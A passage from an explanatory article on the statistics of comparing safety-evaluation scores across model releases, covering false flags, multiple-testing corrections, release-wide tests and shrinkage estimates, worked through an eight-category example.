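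The limits are less reliable on the left of the plot. H crosses its lower limit only if all four flips are for the worse, which happens by chance 6.25% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. Seaton and Manktelow (2012) found similar errors for hospital death rates in *The probability of being identified as an outlier with commonly used funnel plot control limits*. With the normal approximation, a hospital with ordinary performance and 50 or fewer expected deaths had a 2.0% to 8.4% chance of landing above the upper 95% limit. They recommend calculating the limits directly from the probability of each possible count.

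The limits can be too narrow on the right of the plot because they assume that every unit has the same true performance, which is rarely exactly true. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compared methods on data from 41 British heart surgery hospitals. Methods that allowed for extra variation identified three outliers between them but agreed on only one. The uncorrected funnel plot identified several more, both in that dataset and in another.

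One correction is to add the extra variance to the squared standard error, as in the earlier example of changed test conditions. If the typical shift is one point, A's limits widen to ±2.2, and its fall is well inside them. H's limits widen only to ±10.0, so H remains on the border.

### How many flags are false

Measuring each change in standard errors gives every unchanged category the same chance of being falsely flagged, whatever its size. The chance that a flag is false can still vary from one flag to another, because it also depends on how many categories have really got worse and how easily the test can detect the decline.

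Suppose a developer tests 40 categories, four of which have got worse. The test flags 5% of unchanged categories (its error rate) and half of real declines (its power). On average, it will flag two of the four declines and 1.8 of the 36 unchanged categories, so 47% of its 3.8 flags are false. People often mistake the 5% error rate for the share of flags that are false.

If π is the share of categories that have got worse, the share of false flags is approximately

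0.05(1 − π) / (0.05(1 − π) + π × power)

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, π, which is the proportion of categories that got worse. If 20 of the 40 categories had got worse, 9% of flags would be false, and if only one had, 80% would be. A developer can estimate the base rate from past releases, but only roughly, because those comparisons also produced false flags and missed real declines.

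Flags in small categories are more likely to be false because the tests there have less power. Suppose one category in ten truly falls by three points and the others don't change. A one-sided 5% test almost always detects such a fall in a category like A, and about 31% of its flags there are false. In a category like H, the same test detects the fall only 15% of the time, and about 75% of its flags are false. Two flags with the same p-value can therefore differ considerably in how likely they are to reflect a real fall.

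A developer still has reason to investigate H, since missing a decline in a severe safety category could be much worse than spending some time on a false flag. But the developer should expect to find, more often than not, that nothing has changed.

### Exaggerated and reversed changes

Dividing categories into changed and unchanged is a simplification, because retraining a model probably shifts every score at least slightly. Developers often err by mistaking a trivial decline for a serious one. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of how misleading a significant result can be. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant results divided by the size of the true change.

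Suppose the true change in H is −1 point. With a standard error of 5, a measured change must be at least 9.8 points in either direction to be significant in a two-sided 5% test. The chance of a measured fall that large is 3.9%, and the chance of a measured gain that large is 1.5%. So about 28% of significant results have the wrong sign, and in those cases the developer would report an improvement in a category that got worse. Every significant result is also at least 9.8 times the size of the true change.

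The table applies the same calculation to each category size, with a true change of −1 point throughout.

| Category | Smallest significant change | Chance of significance | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B | 1.0 | 52% | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| C, D | 2.0 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| E, F | 3.9 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| G | 4.9 | 7% | 13% | 5.9 |
| H | 9.8 | 5% | 28% | 12 |

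In H, the score changes that reach significance tend to be the ones with extreme noise. A developer who takes a flagged 12-point fall at face value will look for a large cause and may not find one. If they then retrain the model and test again on new items, the score will probably recover most of the 12 points whether or not the retraining helped.

In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a researcher reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3. Other research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from a study of that size would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average. These errors would be so large because, even with 2,972 respondents, the survey's noise was large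 relative to the effect.

The true change assumed in this calculation has to come from outside the data. If the developer uses H's measured fall of 10 points, the test appears to have a power of 52% and an exaggeration ratio of only 1.4, but this is circular because it treats the estimate being checked as the true change. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values from earlier research. For a model developer, the obvious source is the changes in similar categories across past releases, measured with enough items to be reliable.

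Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, doubt that these measures are of much practical use. They argue that if a true change of exactly zero is implausible, researchers should test against the smallest change that matters. To guard against exaggeration, they prefer to report the smallest change that could have been significant, or an estimate adjusted for the bias. They still see the two error measures as useful for teaching and for discussing studies that did not follow good practice.

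Gelman partly agrees. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (Gelman, 2016), he writes that he would not typically use these tools, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by a similar remark, since the 2014 paper recommends the calculations quite forcefully. The disagreement makes little difference when reading a system card, because both sides accept that significant results from noisy tests are exaggerated, and a developer who has set a margin in advance can test against it directly.

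### Real declines that small categories miss

The noise that produces false flags in small categories also hides real declines. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that H has truly fallen by five points and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed. A one-sided 5% test would detect such a fall only 26% of the time. If the result is not significant, the chance of a real fall drops from 10% to 8%. The same result in a category the size of A would reduce that chance almost to zero.

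OpenAI's definition of "comparably" requires only that a difference not be statistically significant. A 40-item category will therefore usually count as comparable even when it has got several points worse, and the developer could make more categories count as comparable by testing fewer items.

Krishnamachari recommends a different procedure for claims that a new system is no worse than an old one. Before running the test, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest fall they will accept. They then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above that limit. With a margin of three points in the worked example, A passes because its interval runs from −2.2 to −0.2. Its decline is statistically significant but probably smaller than the developer cares about. F also fell by 1.2 points, and although that fall is not significant, F fails because its interval runs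 from −5.1 to +2.7, so the developer can't rule out a fall of more than three points. H could not pass even with a measured change of zero, because its interval would extend to −9.8.

Miller's method put the smallest fall detectable in H with 80% power at 14 points. This is optimistic because it assumes that only 10% of items flip, while a true fall of 14 points requires at least 14% to flip. In the best case, where no item improves, a one-sided exact test needs five worsened items to flag a fall and reaches 80% power at a true fall of about 16 points. If another 5% of items flip at random in each direction, the fall must be more than 20 points for the same power. For a reader with only the two scores and no item-by-item results, the smallest detectable fall is about 31 points if both versions pass around half the items.

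To calculate how many items a paired test needs for 80% power, Krishnamachari gives the approximation

n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²

where Δ is the smallest change worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the change on one item. With a flip rate of 10%, s is about 0.32. Detecting a five-point fall in H would take about 320 items, eight times as many as it has, and detecting a three-point fall would take almost 900.

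## Correcting for the number of categories tested

Adding items makes each category's result more reliable, but chance can still produce a flag in any category tested. A developer can limit false flags by requiring stronger evidence in each category. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg are the three most common procedures for this, and each starts from one p-value per category. The worked example uses one-sided p-values from the exact version of McNemar's test.

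### Three procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of categories. With an acceptable rate of 5% and eight categories, the developer flags a category only if its p-value is at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The chance of at least one false flag, known as the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the chances in the separate categories, so it is at most 5% however the categories are related.

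In Holm's procedure, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, flagging categories until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. To see why, suppose five of the eight categories are unchanged. When the developer reaches the first of those five, they have flagged at most three others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/5. The chance that any of the five has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more.

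The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same sorted list but compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/8. The developer finds the last p-value on the list that meets its threshold, then flags that category and every category above it, including any that missed their own thresholds. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. That rate is the share of flags that are false, averaged over many releases, with a release that has no flags counting as zero. Patra and Jha (2026) point out in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, that people often misread it as the probability that a particular flag is false.

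| Category | p-value | Bonferroni, 5% | Holm, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| H | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.345 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| D | 0.382 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.864 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
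| E | 0.885 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| G | 0.895 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

At 5%, no category meets its threshold under any procedure, so the developer flags nothing. At 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg flags A but not H. Bonferroni and Holm would also flag A, because all three procedures have the same threshold for the smallest p-value. When only one result is strong, the choice of error rate matters more than the choice of procedure.

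The procedures can give different results when several categories have low p-values. If seven items in H had flipped, all for the worse, its p-value would be 0.0078. Neither H nor A would meet the first threshold of 0.00625, so Bonferroni and Holm would flag nothing at 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag both, because the second-smallest p-value, A's 0.009, is below 0.0125.

Correction makes declines hardest to detect in small categories. With eight categories, Bonferroni would flag H only if at least eight of its 40 items flipped, all for the worse, which is a fall of 20 points. With the 42 comparisons in OpenAI's August card, it would take ten items, or 25 points. A refinement by the statistician Robert Tarone removes from the count any category with too few flips to reach the threshold. Leaving out H raises the threshold for the others to 0.05/7, or 0.0071, but A's p-value is still above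 it.

### Related categories and lost power

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when categories tend to rise and fall together. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, simulated online experiments at Spotify with eight success metrics. When the metrics were independent and there were no real effects, uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive 34% of the time, and Bonferroni reduced this to 5.1%. When the correlation between metrics was 0.95, the rate was 8.9% without correction and 1.2% with Bonferroni.

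Comparisons that share a model are also correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models on the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests gave a false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% if the tests had been independent. Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%.

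Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee requires independent or positively related tests. A variant, Benjamini-Yekutieli, works under any dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of categories. For eight categories that sum is about 2.7, and A would not be flagged even at 10%. Most developers probably don't need this protection. Their categories contain different items, so the noise from the choice of items is independent, and a shared grader will often push several categories in the same direction.

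But no correction fixes a biased grader, because all of these procedures assume that each p-value is right on its own.

Corrections also make real declines harder to detect. Under the normal approximation, a one-sided 5% test would detect a true fall of 1.2 points in category A about 77% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for eight categories reduces this to 46%. For a true five-point fall in category H, the same correction reduces the detection rate from 26% to 7%. To restore the original power, the developer would need about 1.8 times as many items in A and 3.4 times as many in H.

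Patra and Jha simulated a study with 20 independent outcomes, each compared between two groups of 100 pupils. In one version, nothing had a real effect. In the other, three outcomes improved by 0.4 standard deviations, an effect that a single uncorrected test would detect 81% of the time. They ran each version 20,000 times.

| Procedure at 5% | Any false positive, no real effects | Any false positive, three real effects | False discovery rate, three real effects | Real effects found, of three |
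|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.4% | 58.3% | 21.8% | 2.43 |
| Bonferroni | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.27 |
| Holm | 4.7% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.29 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.8% | 10.9% | 4.2% | 1.54 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.02 |

Correcting at all mattered much more than choosing between Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg. When nothing had changed, the two methods were almost equally strict, because every flag was then false and the error rates they control were the same. The simulation was also a more favorable case than most evaluations of model versions, since every outcome had the same number of pupils and every real effect was large enough to detect fairly easily.

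### Which error to control

Schultzberg argues for controlling the family-wise error rate in product experiments. In an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects that he cites, about 70% of the product changes tested had no effect, and 18% to 25% of significant results from single tests were false. A false positive can lead a team to launch a useless feature and weaken trust in later experiments. He also finds that Bonferroni loses little power compared with Benjamini-Hochberg when real effects are rare. If only one of eight metrics has changed, Benjamini-Hochberg's chance of finding at least one real effect is at most one percentage point higher. If all eight have changed, its chance is about five points higher for independent metrics and 13 points higher for highly correlated ones.

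His simulations also show that Benjamini-Hochberg can produce more false positives than readers might expect from its 5% label. When one metric had a large real effect, the procedure gave at least one false positive about 9% of the time. The real effect's p-value ranks first, so the next p-value only has to fall below twice Bonferroni's threshold.

Bonferroni also gives simpler confidence intervals than Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg. Replacing 5% with 5%/8 in the usual formula gives eight intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. Each extends 2.73 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, so the interval for A runs from −2.6 to +0.2 points. For tests of language models with fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals based on the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni.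 The Šidák threshold for eight categories is 1 − 0.95^(1/8), or 0.0064.

Controlling the false discovery rate is easier to justify in screening, where a flag only leads someone to take a closer look. If a developer investigates ten flags and one is false, they have lost some time, but the other nine investigations were still worthwhile. Benjamini-Hochberg also becomes less strict when many categories have got worse. With 42 comparisons, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0012 for every p-value, while Benjamini-Hochberg's threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.012.

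In *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models go beyond what the user asked for, the correction procedure determined which results remained significant. Researchers tested whether models' scores on one part of the benchmark, called Recovery, correlated with their scores on six existing benchmarks. Three of the six correlations were significant before correction. When corrected as part of a larger set of 36 tests, all three remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none did under Holm. The analysis included only 16 models, so the evidence for these correlations was modest under any procedure.

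A more basic objection to both error rates in safety work is that neither counts missed declines. Schultzberg himself says that strict thresholds make sense when a false positive does much more harm than a missed effect. For a severe category such as H, the missed effect may well do more harm. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a team that investigated every uncorrected result would look at an average of 3.3 outcomes and miss 0.6 of the three real effects. With Bonferroni, it would look at about 1.3 and miss 1.7. Finding one more serious regression seems worth two extra investigations.

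Schultzberg also makes an exception for what he calls guardrail metrics, which must not get worse if a product change is to go ahead. Suppose a developer releases a new version only if the 95% interval for every category rules out a fall of three points or more. If one category has truly fallen by more than three points, the version can be released only if that category passes by mistake, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Adding more categories cannot raise that chance, so the developer doesn't need to correct for them, and doing so would block more good versions. In the worked example, D's ordinary interval starts at −2.4 and passes, but its Bonferroni interval starts at −3.1 and fails.

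If a version must pass every category, testing more categories blocks more good versions. If eight unchanged and independent categories each have a 90% chance of passing, all eight pass only 43% of the time. Each would need a 97% chance for all eight to pass 80% of the time. Schultzberg therefore recommends larger samples for guardrails, but he would still correct across all metrics when any one bad result is enough to stop an experiment. The correction applies to a developer whose release process treats every flag as a reason to stop, and the advice on larger samples applies to one who requires positive evidence of safety in every category.

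### One test for the whole release

A developer may want to know whether a new version has got worse in any category before asking which ones. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests for this. The paper focuses on methods that make a model cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Each test uses the counts of worsened and improved items in every category to calculate one p-value for the whole comparison.

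The pooled test adds up the flips from all categories and applies the exact McNemar test to the totals, as if all the items came from one category.

The max-drop test divides each category's net loss by the square root of its number of flips, which gives the drop in standard errors. The largest of these drops is the test statistic. The test then simulates many releases, keeping each category's number of flips the same but making every flip equally likely to go either way, and records the largest drop in each release. The p-value is the share of simulated releases whose largest drop is at least as large as the real one.

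Fisher's method combines the p-values by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. If nothing has changed and the categories are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are categories. A few moderately low p-values can therefore produce a significant result even if none is significant on its own.

In simulations with up to 20 categories, the pooled test was best at detecting a small decline of about 0.4 points in every category. The max-drop test was best at detecting a 1.6-point decline in only one category. Fisher's method ranked between the two in both cases.

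The three tests were then tried on Llama and Mistral models with six public benchmarks, which had 25,282 items in total. The smallest benchmark, on following instructions, had 541 items, and the largest, made up of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, had 12,032. The control runs made four changes to the setup of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that in theory should not affect its answers: running it again, using different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Small rounding errors still changed some answers, flipping between 1.3% and 2.8% of items. None of the three tests flagged any of these runs, and the lowest p-value was 0.56.

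The table shows some of the other results. The 70-billion-parameter model took only five of the benchmarks, because a scoring problem affected the sixth.

| Model and modification | Change (points) | Items flipped | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point numbers | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | -0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
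| 8B, 8-bit attention memory | -0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | -1.73 | 12.6% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention memory | -0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | -0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

All three tests flagged the 8B model with 8-bit attention memory, although its score fell by only 0.79 points. Its score was unchanged on two benchmarks and rose slightly on one, but fell on the three largest. A rule that ignored drops below two points would have missed this decline. A limit on the share of flips would not have worked either, because the first and third models in the table had almost the same share and only one of them got worse.

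The 8B model with 8-bit weights is harder to judge. Its total score barely changed and the pooled test found no significant change, but on a set of difficult science questions, 17 items got worse and only four got better. Kübler and colleagues count a model as degraded if any of the three tests is significant, so they count this one. That rule could give a false alarm up to 15% of the time, although their simulations suggest the actual rate is lower. The result could still be due to chance, because they made 17 comparisons in this part of the study and judged each at the 5% level.

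They also found a way to run such tests with less computation. Items that never flip do not affect the p-value, so a developer can leave them out when looking only for declines. In ten slightly randomized runs of the 8B model on the largest benchmark, the results for 5,604 items never varied. The remaining items contained 89% of the flips caused by 8-bit attention memory and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. A developer would still need the full set to report an accurate score.

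If items have scores between pass and fail, such as an average over several answers, the developer can use a permutation test. The test randomly reverses the sign of each item's change many times and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the observed one. For one quantized model, the p-value on a set of questions about common misconceptions was 0.0014 with the original scores and 0.047 when the researchers reduced each score to pass or fail.

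In the worked example, 545 items got worse and 525 got better, so the pooled p-value is about 0.28. The max-drop p-value is about 0.06 and the one from Fisher's method is about 0.22, so none of the three is below 0.05.

The pooled and max-drop results differ mainly because only the pooled test counts gains. A had the largest fall, a net loss of 48 items (2.4 standard errors), but B, C, E and G together gained 39 items, which cancels most of that loss in the pooled test. The max-drop p-value depends only on how often chance would produce a fall of at least 2.4 standard errors in at least one of the eight categories. The Bonferroni correction is almost the same calculation, multiplying A's p-value by eight to give 0.075.

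H has almost no influence on either test. It contributes four of the 1,070 flips, and removing it would raise the pooled p-value only from 0.28 to 0.32. In the max-drop test, four flips can amount to at most 2.0 standard errors, so H's drop cannot exceed A's on that scale. A developer who relied on a single test for the whole release could miss a serious decline in a small safety category, and should look at that category separately.

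### A trial with planted effects

A correction for the number of categories is only as reliable as the test it is applied to. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested this on data where they knew which effects were real. They studied how language models judge fictional people with different combinations of identities, such as a particular gender and sexual orientation, to find combinations that models treat differently from what the two identities would predict separately. They had 738 combinations to test, and the largest groups had more than 20 times as many people as the smallest.

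They created 150 datasets in which each identity had its own effect but no combination had an additional one. A common method, which flags combinations that differ more from the average than either identity alone, gave an average of 66.1 false flags per dataset. It calculated p-values assuming that identity had no effect, so it flagged combinations whose effect was only the sum of the two separate effects. Their own method compared each combination with that sum and gave an average of only 0.09 false flags per dataset.

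To correct for the number of combinations, they used a procedure much like the max-drop test. They generated 2,000 datasets with no special effects, adjusted each combination's result for the size of its group, and recorded the largest result in each dataset. They then flagged any real result that exceeded 95% of these maximums. Unlike the max-drop test, this procedure identifies every combination that stands out, and it accounts for the correlations between them.

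When the researchers planted real effects in some combinations, their method found 84% of those effects. The common method found 32% after they repaired its p-values to prevent the false flags. Another published method used a Bonferroni correction but assumed equal noise in every group. When it tested each questionnaire item separately, it raised at least one false flag in every dataset without planted effects. Changing only the standard errors, to allow for unequal noise, reduced this to 3.3% of datasets.

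When the researchers rounded answers to a four- or five-point scale, as in a real questionnaire, their method flagged 20% of datasets with no planted effect, partly because rounding creates small effects of its own. The method also excluded groups of fewer than 50 people, including 47 combinations of caste and social class. A separate test that changed only a person's caste and class labels found a clear effect in 12 of 13 models. A developer worried about a small category such as H could likewise write new items for it, since changing the correction would add no information.

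### What p-values leave out

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the precision of the measurement, so changes of very different sizes can have the same p-value. Patra and Jha describe two trials of a reading app, both with a two-sided p-value of 0.034. In a trial with 100 pupils per group, the app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. In a trial with 10,000 per group, it raises them by 0.03, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.058. If a school district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 would not justify the cost, the second trial would show that the app is not worth buying, while the first would not settle whether it is.

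Whichever correction the developer uses, the estimated falls are still 1.2 points in A and 10 points in H. Sorting by p-value puts A first, although its fall is probably smaller than the three-point margin. H may have fallen by 20 points or hardly at all.

A p-value also doesn't depend on how plausible a change was before the test. H's p-value would be 0.0625 whether or not the developer had just removed the training examples on its subject.

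## Shrinking noisy changes toward the common average

Unlike a multiple-testing correction, shrinkage changes the estimates themselves. It moves each measured change toward the average change across all categories, and moves the noisiest ones furthest. If seven categories have moved by 2.5 points or less, a ten-point fall in the eighth, measured on only 40 items, is probably mostly noise.

### Combining a category's result with the others

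In the usual model, the true changes in all categories come from one normal distribution, the shared prior, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each measured change y equals the category's true change plus normal noise with a known standard error s.

Before looking at a category's own results, the developer's best guess for its true change is μ, which is typically wrong by about τ. The measured change is a second, independent estimate, typically wrong by about s. The most accurate weighted average of two independent estimates weights each by one over its variance:

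estimate = (μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²s² and rearranging gives

estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (y − μ)

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the category's own data. Under this model, the posterior distribution, which describes the true change after taking the data into account, is normal. Its mean is the shrunken estimate, and its standard deviation is s × √weight, which is always smaller than s. We can use this distribution to calculate the probability that a category has got worse.

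If τ is very large, the weight is close to 1 and each category's estimate stays close to its measured change. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) call this no pooling in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. If τ is zero, the weight is 0 and every category gets the same estimate, μ, which is complete pooling. Partial pooling is everything in between, and the standard error matters most there. If τ were 1 point, A would keep 80% of its distance from the average and H would keep 4%.

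### Estimating the average and the spread

A developer rarely knows μ and τ in advance. In empirical Bayes, they estimate both from the same results. The DerSimonian-Laird method, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, does this with a few sums. *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* uses it for its computational efficiency.

The developer first weights each category by 1/s². In the worked example, the weights are 4 for A and B, 1 for C and D, 0.25 for E and F, 0.16 for G and 0.04 for H, which add up to 10.7. The weighted average change is −0.19 points. Next comes a measure of how far the categories scatter around that average:

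Q = sum of (y − average)²/s² = 13.9

If all eight true changes were equal, Q would be about 7 on average, one less than the number of categories. The excess of 6.9 estimates the contribution of real differences between categories. Each unit of τ² raises Q by an average of Σw − Σw²/Σw, where w is a category's weight. Here that is 10.7 − 34.2/10.7, or 7.5. The estimate of τ² is therefore 6.9/7.5, or 0.92, and τ is 0.96 points.

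The developer then recalculates the average with weights of 1/(τ² + s²). Allowing for real differences reduces the largest categories' share of the total weight, with A's dropping from 37% to 26%. The new average, μ, is −0.05. The table uses these rounded values of μ and τ².

| Category | Measured change | Standard error | Weight on own data | Shrunken estimate | Standard deviation | Probability of being worse |
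|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | -1.2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | -0.95 | 0.44 | 98% |
| B | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | +0.38 | 0.44 | 19% |
| C | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 | +0.45 | 0.69 | 26% |
| D | -0.4 | 1.0 | 0.48 | -0.22 | 0.69 | 62% |
| E | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0.19 | +0.33 | 0.86 | 35% |
| F | -1.2 | 2.0 | 0.19 | -0.27 | 0.86 | 62% |
| G | +2.5 | 2.5 | 0.13 | +0.28 | 0.90 | 38% |
| H | -10.0 | 5.0 | 0.04 | -0.40 | 0.94 | 67% |

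H had by far the largest measured fall, but after shrinkage A has the largest estimated fall, more than twice H's. The chance that H has got worse is about two in three, not much higher than for D or F. A has almost certainly got worse, though probably by only about a point.

### Uncertainty in the spread

The estimate for H depends heavily on τ, and eight categories are too few to estimate τ precisely. If τ were zero, all eight categories would have changed by the same amount, every estimate would be −0.19, and every category would have a 73% chance of being worse. The data narrowly fail to rule this out at the 5% level, because Q would be 13.9 or more about 5.3% of the time if τ were zero. The upper 95% limit for τ, found by adding τ² to each squared standard error and recalculating Q, is about 6.7 points.

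With a range this wide, the choice of method matters. Maximum likelihood finds the μ and τ that make the observed changes most probable, which gives τ² = 0.38 here. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* describes an iterative method with simpler weights. It starts from a guess, recalculates τ², replaces any negative result with zero, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In this example, the result is τ² = 0.86.

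*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) estimates τ² by the method of moments, which compares the observed scatter with the scatter expected from noise alone. It suggests weighting units either by precision or equally. In the worked example, precision weights give a τ² of 0.55 and equal weights give 8.4, mainly because equal weighting counts H's ten-point fall as much as A's result.

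Full Bayes averages over the possible values of μ and τ instead of choosing a single value. The developer places a prior on both, calculates how plausible each combination is given the data, and weights each combination's answer by its plausibility. The table uses uniform priors on both, as Gelman and colleagues do in one of their examples.

| Method | τ (points) | Estimate for A | Estimate for H |
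|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete pooling | 0 | -0.19 | -0.19 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.61 | -0.76 | -0.24 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.96 | -0.95 | -0.40 |
| Full Bayes | averaged | -0.90 | -0.80 |
| Moments, equal weights | 2.9 | -1.19 | -3.1 |
| No pooling | unlimited | -1.20 | -10.0 |

A's estimated fall hardly changes once τ is above about one point, but H's keeps growing and exceeds A's when τ passes about 1.75 points.

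Full Bayes gives a 96% probability that A has got worse and a 69% probability that H has, close to the earlier figures. The estimated risk of a large decline changes much more. The probability that H has truly fallen by more than three points is 0.3% with μ and τ fixed at their DerSimonian-Laird estimates, but about 9% when averaged over their plausible values. A developer who treats the estimated τ as exact could dismiss a risk around 30 times as large as they think, in a severe safety category. With so few categories, it seems better to use full Bayes by default, or at least to repeat the calculation for several values of τ.

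Gelman and colleagues revisit a well-known example in which eight schools each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, a university entrance exam. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The most likely value of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, was zero, which would make all eight effects identical. A full Bayesian analysis also averaged over larger values of τ, and its estimates ranged from 5 to 11 points.

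### The James-Stein guarantee

Shrinkage can improve accuracy even without a shared prior. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when someone estimates several means at once, using each sample average separately is not the most accurate method overall. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that always does better. For K measured changes with the same standard error s, it multiplies each one by

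1 − (K − 2)s² / (sum of the squared changes)

In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris showed that this is an empirical Bayes estimate, in which the data determine how much to shrink. In 1975 they applied it and its extensions to real data.

The guarantee applies to the expected total of the squared errors. If there are at least three independent changes with normal noise and a known, equal standard error, shrinkage lowers that total whatever the true changes are. The true changes don't have to come from a normal distribution or resemble each other, although the improvement is tiny when they are very far apart. If the developer shrinks toward the measured average instead of a fixed value such as zero, K − 3 replaces K − 2 and the guarantee requires at least four categories.

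The guarantee applies to the total error across categories, not to each category separately. For given values of μ and τ, shrinkage lowers a category's expected squared error only if its true change lies within √(s² + 2τ²) of μ. With the estimates from the worked example, this distance is 1.4 points for A and 5.2 for H. If H were the most seriously damaged category, with a true change of −10, its shrunken estimate would typically be wrong by 9.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the measured change. Shrinkage might still reduce the total error over many categories.

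Unequal standard errors complicate the guarantee further. Armstrong and colleagues mention one solution, which is to divide each change by its standard error before shrinking it. In the worked example, the James-Stein formula then multiplies every change by 1 − 6/14.3, or 0.58, so A becomes −0.7 and H becomes −5.8. The guarantee applies to errors in units of each category's standard error, so a five-point error in H counts no more than a half-point error in A.

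This estimate for H is more than ten times the −0.40 in the earlier table because the two methods treat category size differently. The normal model assumes that true changes vary by the same number of points in large and small categories. Dividing by the standard error shrinks every category's change by the same proportion, which makes sense if true changes tend to be larger in the categories with noisier tests. Eight results are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

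*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) gives a rule of thumb for deciding whether a shared model is worth fitting. The developer estimates an overall shrinkage between 0 and 1. The separate estimates are good enough if this value is near 0, and the common average is good enough if it is near 1. For a set of 31 hospitals, the estimate was 0.70, which suggested that partial pooling would do better than either. In the worked example, the James-Stein calculation gives 0.42, which is also far from both 0 and 1.

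Xie, Kou and Brown (2012), in *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model*, developed another approach for unequal standard errors. It chooses the μ and τ that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), instead of those that best fit the normal model. SURE estimates a shrinkage rule's total squared error without requiring the true values. According to *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* (2018), Xie and colleagues proved that the resulting estimates are asymptotically optimal compared with likelihood and moment estimates. They stress that this optimality doesn't depend heavily on the noise being normal.

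Asymptotic here means that the number of categories grows without limit, and the worked example has only eight. If the developer fixes μ at zero in that example, SURE gives a τ of about 7.7 points and leaves H at −7.0. H accounts for 60% of the total noise variance, so its result largely determines τ. Minimising total error in points is also a questionable aim for a system card, because it gives the noisiest category the most weight.

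### Intervals around shrunken estimates

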